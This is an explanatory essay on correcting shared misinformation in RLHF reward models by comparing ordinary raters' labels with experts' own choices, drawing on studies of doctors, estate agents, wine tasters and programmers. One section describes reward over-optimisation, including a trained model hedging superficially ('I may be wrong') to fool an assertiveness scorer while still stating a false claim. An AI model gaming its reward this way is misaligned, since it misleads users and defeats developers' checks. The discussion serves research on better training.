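A developer could also count experts' labels more heavily instead of subtracting a bias. If 100 experts and 10,000 ordinary raters compare A and B, each expert must count as much as roughly 65 ordinary raters just for the two answers to score equally. To recover the informed gap of 1, the developer would have to give the ordinary raters no weight. Weighting also has no effect on comparisons that no expert has made.

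Often the developer doesn't know which raters are experts, but statisticians have long estimated this from the labels themselves. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the earliest methods is a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together. Without an outside check, such a method tends to give more weight to raters who agree with the rest. If most raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, it could rate the doctors as unreliable.

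Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, applied the idea of expertise to RLHF by simulating four teachers, each reliable about one part of a control task and less reliable about the rest. When the algorithm sent each comparison to the best-qualified teacher instead of a random one, the average final score for making a simulated figure walk rose from 259 to 890. For balancing a pole on a cart, it rose from 396 to 756, but scores varied so much across the five runs that chance could explain this difference. The researchers told the algorithm how expert each teacher was, which they acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

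In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated 21 teachers of known reliability who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. An algorithm that picked the most informative teacher for each comparison learned more accurately than one that always picked the most reliable. The first algorithm began with reliable teachers, whose choices showed whether a feature was good or bad, then moved on to less reliable ones, whose occasional mistakes showed how much the feature mattered.

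In both studies, a teacher with no expertise chooses at random, and no teacher consistently prefers the worse option the way misinformed raters do. Barnett and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the true rewards, but only for teachers who are more likely than not to choose the better option. They note that the model leaves out systematic bias. If teachers shared a false belief, the same algorithm would become more and more certain of the wrong rewards.

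Weighting a rater's labels can reverse them only if the weight can be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value α and models the log-odds of the rater's choice as α times the gap in reward. The method uses a rater's labels as given if α is positive, ignores them if it is near zero and reverses them if it is negative. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

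The method needs most raters to be reliable because flipping the signs of the reward and every trust value does not change the predicted labels. If most raters believe antibiotics treat colds, the method could reverse the doctors' choices instead. A developer who can identify some of the doctors could prevent this by fixing their trust values at a positive number.

A single trust value per rater is still too crude to correct for misinformation. A rater who is wrong about antibiotics may be right about insulin, so reversing all her labels would corrupt the correct ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a similar pattern for stress, with its effects concentrated in the kinds of prompt where a rater's state affects judgment.

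### Scoring at full knowledge

The soda study suggests a variant that needs no expert choices. The developer gives every rater a short quiz and trains the reward model to predict labels from the two answers and the rater's quiz score. When the reward model later scores answers for training, the developer sets the quiz score to a specialist's level.

Suppose 5,000 raters score 40% on a quiz about antibiotics and their choices give a reward gap of 0.92 in favour of A, while another 5,000 score 60% and give a gap of 0.28 in favour of A. The gap moves 0.64 towards B as the score rises by 20 points. If we extend the line to a score of 100%, the gap is 1 in favour of B, with a standard error of about 0.11, half what we would get from 100 experts.

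As in the soda study, this estimate depends on the line staying straight at high scores. A neural network's predictions may not follow a straight line, and no labels constrain them at scores that nobody reached. A few dozen expert choices would be a useful check, even if they were too few to train on.

This variant has the advantage that nobody has to guess which features are linked to the bias, because the model can learn how labels change with knowledge for each kind of answer. As with soda, though, the quiz has to cover the facts that matter to the choice, and raters who know more must have the same tastes as raters who know less.

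### Finding the mistaken labels

Other researchers look for individual labels that seem wrong. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then weighted each label from 0 to 1, giving less weight to choices that were more likely to be biased. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions that provoke known errors of reasoning, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as better three times out of four.

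The untrained model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training on these labels, accuracy fell to 1.8%, but with the adjusted weights it rose to 67.6%. With five biased labels for every correct one, accuracy with the adjusted weights was still 53.5%.

The weights can't fall below zero, so the method never turns a label for A into a label for B. It reverses the ranking only if some raters chose correctly and their labels outweigh the others. In the antibiotics example, where 35% of raters choose B, B ranks above A if labels for A get less than about half the weight of labels for B. If every rater chose A, no set of weights would reverse the ranking. Even when B ranks higher, the size of its lead depends on the developer's settings, so it is not an estimate of informed utility.

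Here a language model takes the place of the expert, so the results depend on which biases it can recognise. Horter and colleagues report that accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four kinds that it detected less than 55% of the time. They also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the model where it was consistently wrong. A current language model would probably catch labels based on the false belief that antibiotics cure colds. Human experts have more to add where the model makes the same mistake as the raters.

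In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a small set of trusted comparisons instead. An influence function estimates how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. If the error would rise, the label is suspect. In separate tests on 15,000 labels from a public Anthropic dataset, the researchers flipped 6.6% to favour longer answers and 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen flipped label ranked as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy.

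As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough for accurate detection, which is encouraging for a developer with few experts. But accuracy fell to 62% when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset, so doctors' choices about their own illnesses may not work well for checking labels on patients' questions.

Reversing the most suspect labels improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted sets. This can undo a shared error, but the developer has to know how many labels to reverse. Every label that prefers A to B has the same influence, whoever gave it, so the developer can't use the scores to tell which of those raters were misinformed. In the antibiotics example, reversing all the labels for A would make B the unanimous choice, when only 73% of informed people choose it. The developer should reverse 38 of every 65 labels for A, and can learn that number only from the experts'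 choices.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, helping a non-expert, Bob. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob labelled 8,218. After Bob used the influence scores to adjust his labelling, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. But the two had the same information about each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and differed only in how much weight they gave to each. The experiment therefore taught Bob to copy Alice's tastes rather than correcting a false belief.

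### How often experts and raters disagree

The value of this correction depends on how much real experts and ordinary raters differ. In a study by Min and colleagues, human reviewers judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels from the Anthropic dataset to be wrong, and 47 of the 100 that looked most suspect. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite earlier work on language models in which crowd workers often disagreed with the researchers who had hired them. These comparisons show that ordinary labels contain many errors, but neither compares specialists such as doctors or lawyers with lay people.

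A rate of disagreement is also weak evidence of shared error. In the antibiotics example, an expert and a misinformed rater would disagree 57% of the time, but two experts would disagree 39% of the time and two misinformed raters 46%. A study of doctors and crowd workers would therefore have to report which answers each group favoured, not just how often they agreed. Having several doctors judge each pair would also help researchers tell a difference between the groups from ordinary variation among doctors.

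### Answers unlike those the experts compared

The correction for replies C and D assumed that the raters' bias depends on assertiveness. But in the antibiotics example, most of the bias comes from raters believing the false claim, and reply A happens to be both false and assertive.

In another pair, answer E is confident and correct ("No, antibiotics do nothing for a cold"), and answer F is hedged and wrong ("They might well help"). If informed people favour E by 1 and the raters' false belief adds 1.6 to F, the ordinary gap in favour of E is −0.6. Because E is one unit more assertive than F, the procedure subtracts another 1.6, which gives −2.2. This doubles the error from 1.6 to 3.2.

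Adding a second feature, such as whether an answer recommends antibiotics, would solve this only if the two features varied independently across the pairs the experts compared. A and B differ in both features, so the developer can estimate only their combined effect from choices between them. One way to get suitable pairs is to rewrite answers so that only one feature changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did to test reward models, and then offer both versions to experts who have asked the question for themselves.

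A correction can also fail when it spreads to subjects that raters understand. Suppose they know that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, and they rightly favour a firm answer over a hedged one by 0.5. If the answers differ by one unit of assertiveness, subtracting 1.6 makes the corrected model favour the hedged answer by 1.1. To test for this, a developer can set aside expert choices from several subjects and check whether the corrected model predicts them better than the ordinary one. If it does worse on diabetes, the correction should not apply there.

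### When training exploits the correction

A correction that works well on the pairs people compared can still fail once training begins. The corrected reward for an answer is u + b − b̂, where u is the answer's informed utility, b is the bias, and b̂ is the estimate of that bias. Training favours answers with high u, but also answers for which b̂ greatly underestimates b.

Reward models have this problem even without correction. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models write 32 answers to each of a large set of questions with checkable solutions. They had reward models pick the best of K answers, for K from 1 to 32. A larger K makes it more likely that one answer is correct, but also that one scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model. On a set of programming problems, many reward models showed signs of the second effect, which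 researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose the developer estimates κ at 2.0 when its true value is 1.6, an error that 100 expert choices can easily produce. The corrected reward then gives an answer 0.4 too much for every unit by which it is less assertive. This hardly affects the comparison between A and B, because B is better anyway. But training may lead the system to write answers three units less assertive than B, which nobody has compared. The reward for such an answer would be 1.2 too high, more than the whole informed gap between A and B. At β = 5, the harder of the two training strengths in the earlier example, this error alone would multiply the odds of writing it by about 400. The developer wanted to stop the system from being confidently wrong, but would end up with one that avoids making any definite claims.

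If the estimate were too low, at 1.2, the reward would still favour overconfident answers, though less than before.

Training can also exploit how the developer measures a feature. If a language model scores assertiveness, an answer might open with "I may be wrong" and get a low score, yet still state the false claim as firmly as ever. Raters who share the false belief would still like it, and the correction would subtract too little. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in earlier reward systems that use language models to score rubric items.

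The most direct safeguard is to repeat the expert comparisons. After each round of training, the developer offers experts the system's current answers and estimates κ again. Training less hard between rounds keeps the system's answers closer to those people have already compared.

The developer can also build the uncertainty about κ into the reward. For example, the developer could subtract 2.0 from the reward for each unit by which an answer is more assertive than the starting model's typical answer, and add only 1.2 for each unit by which it is less assertive. If the true κ is between 1.2 and 2.0, an answer can't gain from the error in κ by being extreme in either direction. However, the system will sometimes pass over a good answer because it is unusually firm or cautious.

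## What experts choose for themselves and what they recommend to others

A developer who wanted doctors' views on chatbot answers would probably hire some to compare answers. That would be quick, and the doctors could work through any pairs the developer picked. But it would produce expert labels, while the correction to the reward model assumes choices that doctors make for themselves.

An expert label includes a guess about what the patient wants, as well as pressures such as pay, professional norms and the risk of blame. If Δû is the expert's guess at the patient's informed gap and Δm is everything that matters to her only as an adviser, the log-odds of her label are

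Label gap = Δû + Δm

In the earlier case where patients dislike hedging more than doctors do, the patients' informed gap in favour of B was 0.7 and their bias towards A was 1.3. Suppose the doctors guess that gap correctly, but the company instructs labellers to reward caution, which adds 0.8 in B's favour. The labels then favour B by 1.5, and a developer who treats them as informed utility estimates the bias at 2.1. Using the doctors' own choices instead would give an estimate of 1.6, which is closer to the true 1.3 but still too high.

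These numbers are invented. Evidence on how far experts' advice departs from what they do themselves comes mostly from estate agents and doctors.

### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent usually earns a small percentage of the sale price. If her share is 1.5% and waiting another week or two would raise the price by $10,000, she gains $150 for the extra work, and most of the rest goes to the client. She therefore has a reason to recommend the first decent offer to a client, but more reason to wait when she sells her own home, because she keeps the whole gain.

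Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that homes that real estate agents owned sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for recorded differences between the homes. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000.

An agent knows the local market equally well whether she is selling her own house or a client's, so her incentives can explain the difference but her knowledge can't. Her incentives matter only because the client knows less, since a client who knew what the house could fetch would turn down the early offer. The result therefore supports an explanation that combines the agent's incentives with the client's lack of information. The difference could also arise because agents own homes with attractive features that the records miss, or because they are more patient sellers than most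 people.

A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a similar incentive to settle on an answer early, because she saves time and any harm from a careless label falls on someone else.

### Doctors giving birth

American obstetricians paid by the procedure typically earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) tested whether mothers who are doctors have fewer caesareans. They matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's list of licensed doctors, and compared 3,286 doctors with about 579,000 other mothers. All were having their first child, and at least one parent in each family had a college degree.

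In most hospitals, 29.1% of mothers who weren't doctors had a caesarean. Mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have one, after controls for age, income, medical risks and other characteristics. The whole difference came from caesareans that followed an attempt at labour. Planned caesareans were as common among doctors as among other mothers, and doctors were more likely to have labour induced, which is evidence against the explanation that doctors generally dislike medical intervention.

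Little of the gap comes from doctors choosing better hospitals or obstetricians. Comparing mothers within the same hospital reduces the gap to 1.7 points. In Texas, where the records name the obstetrician, doctors were 2.5 points less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

The Texas records also list most doctors' specialties. Mothers whose specialty gave them relevant knowledge, such as surgeons and paediatricians, were about 4 percentage points less likely than non-doctors to have a caesarean. For doctors in other fields, the difference was about 1 percentage point. Similarly, pharmacists bought differently from other shoppers when choosing medicine but not when choosing salt.

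The most informative test uses hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of health insurer. The HMO pays most of its doctors a salary and bears the cost of surgery, so its hospitals have a reason to do fewer caesareans. The table adds the differences that Johnson and Rehavi estimate to the other mothers' rate in most hospitals.

| Caesarean rate, adjusted | Most hospitals | HMO-owned hospitals |
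|---|---|---|
| Other mothers | 29.1% | 24.2% |
| Doctors | 27.1% | 27.7% |

Other mothers' caesarean rate changes with the hospital's incentives, while doctors' rate hardly changes. Doctors have more caesareans than other mothers in HMO-owned hospitals, so a stronger preference for vaginal birth would not by itself explain why they have fewer in the other hospitals. In most hospitals, doctors and their babies also had fewer complications. Serious tears, for example, were 1.2 percentage points less common among doctors, against an average of 8.9%.

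This is good evidence that incentives distort the care of patients who know less, and that informed patients partly escape it. It is weaker evidence about the exact rate an informed patient would want. Only 520 doctors gave birth in HMO-owned hospitals, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap between them and other mothers there is about 1 to 10 points. Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out that obstetricians take more care with colleagues. The mother also doesn't decide alone. In their model, an obstetrician gives better advice to a patient who seems likely to spot bad advice, so some of the difference may come from what the obstetrician proposes rather than what the doctor giving birth chooses.

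### Doctors as ordinary patients

The difference nearly disappears across a wider range of care. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, compared doctors who were patients themselves with other patients, and found that the doctors did little better at avoiding overused services or getting underused ones. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the researchers concluded that most overuse and underuse probably has causes other than patients' lack of information. They suggested that even patients who know nearly everything relevant may defer to the doctor treating them.

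These findings conflict less with the childbirth study than they seem to. Doctors in that study had only 7% fewer caesareans than other mothers, and doctors in unrelated specialties barely differed from other mothers. A dermatologist with back pain may likewise have little expertise in treating it.

If deference is the explanation, the sophisticated-shopper approach can miss bias. Suppose every patient, doctor or not, takes whatever the treating doctor recommends. Experts and non-experts then have the same log-odds, and subtracting one from the other gives an estimated bias of zero, even if the recommendations are poor and most patients hold false beliefs about them. The same could happen with a chatbot if doctors accepted its first answer without much thought. A developer who found no gap between experts and other users would need to check that the experts had used their own judgment.

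Experts also skip health measures they believe work. *Medical screening tests and vaccination among hospital-based physicians in Israel* (2022) reports that most of the physicians surveyed thought screening tests worked, but no more than half had taken them, mainly for lack of time. *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* (2026) reports that only 27% of 390 health workers surveyed in China had had a flu vaccine in the previous year. Of the 90 who had never had one, 57% said they forgot and 23% found it too expensive, while 14% thought it didn't work.

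If we treated these choices as informed utility, they would imply that flu vaccines and screening aren't worth the trouble. Cost and time are real reasons to skip them, and a patient may share those reasons, but forgetting isn't a judgment about the vaccine. Here the health workers' advice is probably better evidence than their behaviour.

### What doctors would take and what they would recommend

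Doctors' advice can differ from their own preferences even when no money is involved. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (2011), Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher surveyed American primary care doctors about one of two imaginary cases. Each case offered two treatments for a deadly illness, one of which gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned the doctors either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to one.

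The survey covered 940 doctors, The Wall Street Journal reported. Those who imagined being the patient were more likely to choose the treatment with the higher risk of death and fewer side effects. The researchers say this is because making a recommendation changes how doctors think about the decision. Moyer (2011), writing for a medical newspaper, reports that the researchers urge doctors to ask about a patient's values before recommending anything.

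Differences in information or pay do not explain this result, because both groups saw the same facts and nobody earned more by recommending one treatment. The doctors were randomly assigned a question, so the question itself must have caused the difference. However, none of the doctors were ill, so even those who imagined being the patient were not strictly choosing for themselves.

A developer could use this design cheaply by asking half of the hired doctors which answer is better for a patient and the other half which they would want if they had the cold themselves. A difference would show that the doctors' role affects their labels. Even if there were no difference, payment and the lack of personal consequences could still be distorting both sets of answers.

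People's advice doesn't always differ from their own preferences in the same direction, so a developer can't correct for the difference by assuming that it does. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* (2014), 7% of physicians would accept an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit, but only 3% would recommend it. Among healthy people without medical training, the difference was reversed, with 10% accepting the therapy and 21% recommending it.

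Specialists in urological cancer were also more willing to offer patients a clinical trial than to enter one themselves. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990), in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?*, asked 227 specialists about trials comparing the two treatments their colleagues most favoured. Of those who replied, 29% would enter such a trial themselves and 45% would offer it to their patients.

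Experts' log-odds of choosing the melanoma therapy for themselves are about 0.9 higher than their log-odds of recommending it to others, while for the trials they are about 0.7 lower. These shifts are large compared with the bias of 1.6 in the antibiotics example, and a developer could not have predicted their direction.

### The case for expert labels

Experts' own choices are not always better evidence than their recommendations. MJA InSight+ (2011), an Australian medical news site, argued from the survey of 940 doctors that people may decide better for others than for themselves. It suggested that a doctor who is ill might do well to ask what she would recommend to a patient.

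Omission bias is the tendency to accept a risk from doing nothing rather than a smaller risk from acting, as when someone refuses a vaccine. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) tested whether people become more willing to act when they choose for somebody else. Participants imagined being a patient, a doctor treating one patient, a medical director writing guidelines or a parent, and their choices for others differed from their choices for themselves. If experts also have omission bias when their own health is at stake, their choices for themselves contain a bias that their labels may lack.

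Experts' own choices also reflect values on which they disagree. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* (1991) reports that university cancer specialists, asked how they would proceed if they had cancer themselves, reached no consensus for many forms of the disease. The specialists presumably shared much of their knowledge, so personal values may explain part of the disagreement. Patients who need a specialist's knowledge have no reason to adopt the specialist's values as well.

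Experts can take the patient's situation into account when they label answers. For example, a developer can tell a kidney specialist that the person asking is 70, lives alone and takes two other medicines, and ask which answer would help that person more. The specialist may never have made such a decision for themselves. Developers can also have doctors label answers to a random sample of patients' questions, but doctors' own choices can't cover such a sample.

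In the invented example with the company guidelines, the doctors guessed correctly about patients. If the developer removed the instruction to reward caution, and nothing else distorted the labels, the labels would give the patients' true gap of 0.7, while the doctors' own choices would not. Whether labels or own choices are better therefore depends on whether Δm is larger than the error from treating doctors' tastes as patients' tastes.

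A developer with both kinds of data could have the same doctors label pairs from their own earlier questions, this time on behalf of a patient. Comparing these labels with the doctors' own choices would show how much the role of adviser matters, but not how much of the difference comes from caution about blame and how much from a sincere belief that patients want something else. Changing the guidelines or the pay for a random half of the doctors would help separate these two causes.

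### Own choices of AI outputs

Programmers are probably the easiest experts to observe. A programmer who asks an AI system for a function may get two versions and keep one in her own code. She has to repair it if it breaks, so her choice is closer to a pharmacist buying aspirin for himself than to a comparison she is paid to make. She can also learn more about the code by running it. The code she still has a month later reflects what she learned, although code can also survive because nobody looked at it again, or disappear because the project changed.

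Convenience affects these choices too. A programmer may keep the version that appeared first or loaded faster, or the one that looks like the code she already has. A developer can measure some of these effects by randomising them. Suppose programmers keep version X over version Y with log-odds of 1.5 when X appears first and 0.5 when it appears second. If appearing first always helps by the same amount, the log-odds in favour of X would be 1 without the order effect, and appearing first adds 0.5. The developer could measure the effect of speed by randomly delaying one version. Habit is harder to measure, because a developer can't randomly assign programmers years of experience with one style.

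A doctor's choice of which system to pay for is much weaker evidence about any particular answer, because it also depends on price, speed, habit and what her hospital has already bought. If she is choosing a tool for treating patients, only some of the consequences fall on her.

Even without these complications, a subscription covers thousands of answers. Suppose two systems differ only on antibiotics questions, which make up one in 200, and one system's answers to those are better by 1. If doctors value a system at the average of its answers, the gap between the systems is 0.005. Distinguishing this from zero at the usual 95% level would take about 600,000 doctors' choices. Subscriptions might show which system doctors prefer overall, but a developer who wanted to correct the antibiotics answer would need doctors' choices between individual answers.

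People's own choices are harder to interpret when they let an AI agent choose for them. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models the agent's choices as a mixture, in which the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own preferences otherwise. Suppose a doctor would pick B 73% of the time, the agent following only its own preferences would pick B half the time, and α is 0.6. The agent then picks B 64% of the time, and a developer who mistook the agent's choices for the doctor's would estimate an informed gap of 0.57 instead of 1.

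Suleymanov proves that an analyst who sees both the agent's choices and the user's own can recover α and both sets of preferences, provided that the agent's relative odds of choosing between two options change when a third is added or removed. With only the agent's choices, and at least four options, the analyst can usually recover the two sets of preferences but not tell which belongs to the user. Knowing which set is the user's matters most for the sophisticated-shopper approach, so records of choices made by software would be of little use without some choices that the doctors made themselves.

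### Learning from instructions or from choices

A developer could ask experts to write down what they want instead of collecting their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these methods in an experiment on gambling. They asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. Their bonus came from one randomly selected decision, made either by them or by an agent, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

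An agent that saw only the first 13 choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, especially as an agent with no information about the participant predicted 65%. An agent needed only two earlier choices to predict as well as one that saw the instructions, as long as those choices weren't easy ones that almost everybody would answer the same way.

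The instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When a language model wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as when the choices were used directly. A developer could likewise collect doctors' choices between answers and have a language model draft a guideline from them. The doctors could then read the draft and object to it, which is harder to do with reward model scores.

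The experiment measured how well each method predicted what people would choose, not what would serve them best. Some participants' choices broke standard rules of consistency. For example, some people prefer a safe prize to a risky one but reverse their preference when the chance of winning each prize shrinks by the same proportion. Such reversals made people harder to predict by either method, but they reduced the accuracy of predictions from instructions more. An agent that learns from choices may predict these people better partly because it copies their inconsistencies. Participants also saw each lottery's average payment and range of prizes, so false beliefs about the options were unlikely to affect the results much. Where options are harder to understand, the advantage of learning from choices rather than instructions could be smaller or larger.

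When the agent had both the choices and the instructions, and they pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A developer who gave a system both a doctor's guideline and the doctor's past choices could therefore get different results depending on the model.

Ellis and Huang also let participants decide which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, a result that could be due to chance. A developer should therefore test both methods on choices the experts haven't yet made, rather than ask the experts which method represents them better.

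## When experts and non-experts want different things

However carefully a developer collects experts' own choices, those choices reveal what the experts want. Using them to correct other people's labels requires both groups to want the same things once they know the same facts. If the other assumptions behind the subtraction of log-odds hold, the gap between the two groups is

Lₙ − Lₑ = Δbₙ + T

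where Δbₙ is the non-experts' misinformation bias and T is the taste difference, Δuₙ − Δuₑ.

In the painkiller illustration, ordinary households' log-odds of buying the national brand were 1.27 higher than pharmacists'. If their log-odds would still be 0.3 higher when fully informed, because they find a familiar name more comforting than pharmacists do, the bias is only 0.97. Informed households would then choose the national brand about 12% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. If informed households' log-odds were instead 0.3 lower than pharmacists', the bias would be 1.57.

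Both cases fit the purchase records exactly, and more purchases would not help to choose between them.

### Tastes that come with a profession

Some differences in taste exist before experts start training, because people choose their work partly for what they like. Someone who has been fussy about butter since childhood is more likely to become a chef. Other differences come from the training.

Wine is a useful case because a blind tasting removes beliefs about price and reputation. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) uses 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and neither they nor the people serving knew anything about a wine except its colour. They rated each wine bad, okay, good or great before discussing it. About 12% of the tasters had some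 training, such as a sommelier course, and the researchers counted them as experts.

If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the model predicts that non-experts will rate it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale and experts about 7 points higher. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but the evidence that experts prefer expensive wine is weaker, significant only at the 10% level. Price and training together explain only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

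In the model, the two groups agree about a wine that costs $25.70. Experts rate cheaper wines lower than non-experts do, and more expensive wines higher. Dropping the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample makes both slopes steeper and lowers the price at which the groups agree to about $12, so the exact price means little.

A wine shop might assume that ordinary drinkers would choose the same wines as trained tasters if they knew more. It would then steer those drinkers towards bottles they enjoy slightly less. Many of them might not notice any difference. Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments by Weil in which people tried three glasses, two from the same bottle, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 40% and 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other. Of those who could tell the wines apart,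 only about half preferred the one with the better reputation.

A difference in taste can also hide misinformation. Suppose that, leaving price aside, ordinary drinkers would prefer a cheap bottle to an expensive one by 0.3 in log-odds, but their belief that expensive wine tastes better adds 0.8 to the expensive bottle. Their log-odds of choosing the expensive bottle are then 0.5. If experts actually prefer that bottle by 0.5, subtracting the experts' log-odds from the ordinary drinkers' gives an estimated bias of zero, when the true bias is 0.8.

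Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether experts acquire their taste or have an innate ability that leads them to take wine courses. Either way, an ordinary drinker choosing a bottle tonight doesn't have an expert's palate.

### When knowledge changes what is useful

AI answers raise a more difficult problem, because an expert and a novice can both judge answers correctly and still need different ones. Suppose a doctor whose child has a fever asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give. Answer G gives the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the minimum time between doses. Answer H converts the same dose into millilitres of a common syrup and explains how to measure it. Both are correct. The doctor chooses G because she can read it in a few seconds and do the arithmetic herself. A parent without medical training may be unable to use G or may get the dose wrong.

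Suppose doctors favour G by 1, while other parents would favour H by 1.2 if they were informed. These parents also wrongly assume that longer answers are more accurate, which adds 0.3 to their preference for H. Their log-odds of choosing H are therefore 1.5, compared with −1 for doctors. A developer who attributes the whole gap to misinformation estimates a bias of 2.5. The true bias is 0.3, and the other 2.2 is a difference in what the two groups need.

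After the correction, the reward favours G by 1. If the starting model writes G and H equally often, training at β = 1 raises the share of G to 73%. This lowers the average informed utility of an answer for an ordinary parent by 0.28, so she is worse off than with no training. Training on the uncorrected labels would have lowered the share of G to 18% and raised her average informed utility by 0.38. At β = 5, the corrected system writes G more than 99% of the time.

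Predicting labels at a specialist's quiz score would cause the same harm. Raters who know more medicine need the explanation less, so their preference for H weakens as their scores rise. Extrapolating that trend to a doctor's score could make G the winner.

Part of the difficulty is that "informed" is ambiguous. If the parent knew everything the doctor knows, she would choose G too, because she would no longer need the explanation. But she will read the answer without that knowledge, so the developer needs to know what she would choose if she understood what each answer would do for her as she is now. Doctors' own choices show only what suits someone who already has a doctor's knowledge.

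The problem is smaller in the antibiotics example, because a false claim about antibiotics is bad for both doctors and patients. So experts' own choices are safer evidence about which claims an answer should make than about how long or technical it should be. A developer could offer doctors pairs of answers that match in length and detail but make different claims, and use their choices to correct only for the difference in claims.

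Research on teaching suggests that the case of G and H is realistic. Psychologists call it expertise reversal when a method that helps beginners stops helping, or does harm, as they learn more. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and an explanation, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

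Those experts may have differed from the novices in more than knowledge. To avoid this problem, *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* assigned students at random to become "experts". All 93 students studied statistical data analysis, but the "experts" received an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. The researchers also assigned students at random to a computer program with or without explanations. They found expertise reversal in a test of applying the material to new problems, but not in a test of remembering it. So knowledge alone, without selection into a profession, can change which version of a text works better for someone.

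According to The eLearning Coach's *novice versus expert design strategies*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 5,924 participants concluded that the effect is robust, though it varies with the subject and the level of education. However, experts don't always need less information. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, suggests that extra information may give them new ideas because they have more working memory to spare. All this research is about learning, so it doesn't show how much experts' and non-experts' tastes would differ when they want a chatbot's answer to act on.

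### Errors and fashions that experts share

It is also impossible to tell from choices alone whether experts differ from non-experts in taste or are making errors of their own. Professional fashions are a likely source of such errors. Suppose programmers choose code built on a popular software library over plainer code with log-odds of 0.8, but 0.5 of that comes from overestimating how long the library will remain in use. Beginners who have never heard of the library choose it with log-odds of 0.3, the same log-odds that well-informed people would have. The subtraction then assigns the beginners a bias of 0.5 against the library, even though the programmers made the error.

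Agreement among experts doesn't rule out fashion as the cause of their preferences, because experts who follow the same fashion also agree. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study which found that one wine critic, Robert Parker, raised the price of Bordeaux through his ratings. They also cite the economist Quandt, who argues that many wine ratings convey no information and that experts do not agree much.

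A developer could compare experts who trained at different times and in different countries. Antibiotics have the same effect on a cold everywhere, while medical fashions tend to vary with time and place. If doctors who qualified in France in 1990 choose the same answer as doctors who qualified in Japan in 2020, fashion is a less likely explanation, although some errors are old and widespread.

### Testing for a taste difference

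Researchers can reduce the taste difference by comparing experts with non-experts who are similar in other ways, as the painkiller study did with income, age and household size. A developer could match doctors and raters on education, language and the reason for asking a question. Differences in taste that nobody recorded would remain. Matching also can't solve the problem of answers G and H, because the parents who can use G as easily as a doctor already know what a doctor knows. Matching on that trait would remove the difference in knowledge that the comparison depends on.

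Following the same people as they learn takes care of selection, since each person starts with his or her own tastes. A developer could record medical students' choices between answers in their first and final years, and use law students to allow for changes that come with age. But medical school teaches far more than what antibiotics do. By the final year, the students may have acquired new tastes, and they will certainly need less explanation. Teaching people one fact and repeating the comparison the same day would leave less time for anything else to change. (Developers can also give the information to raters chosen at random.)

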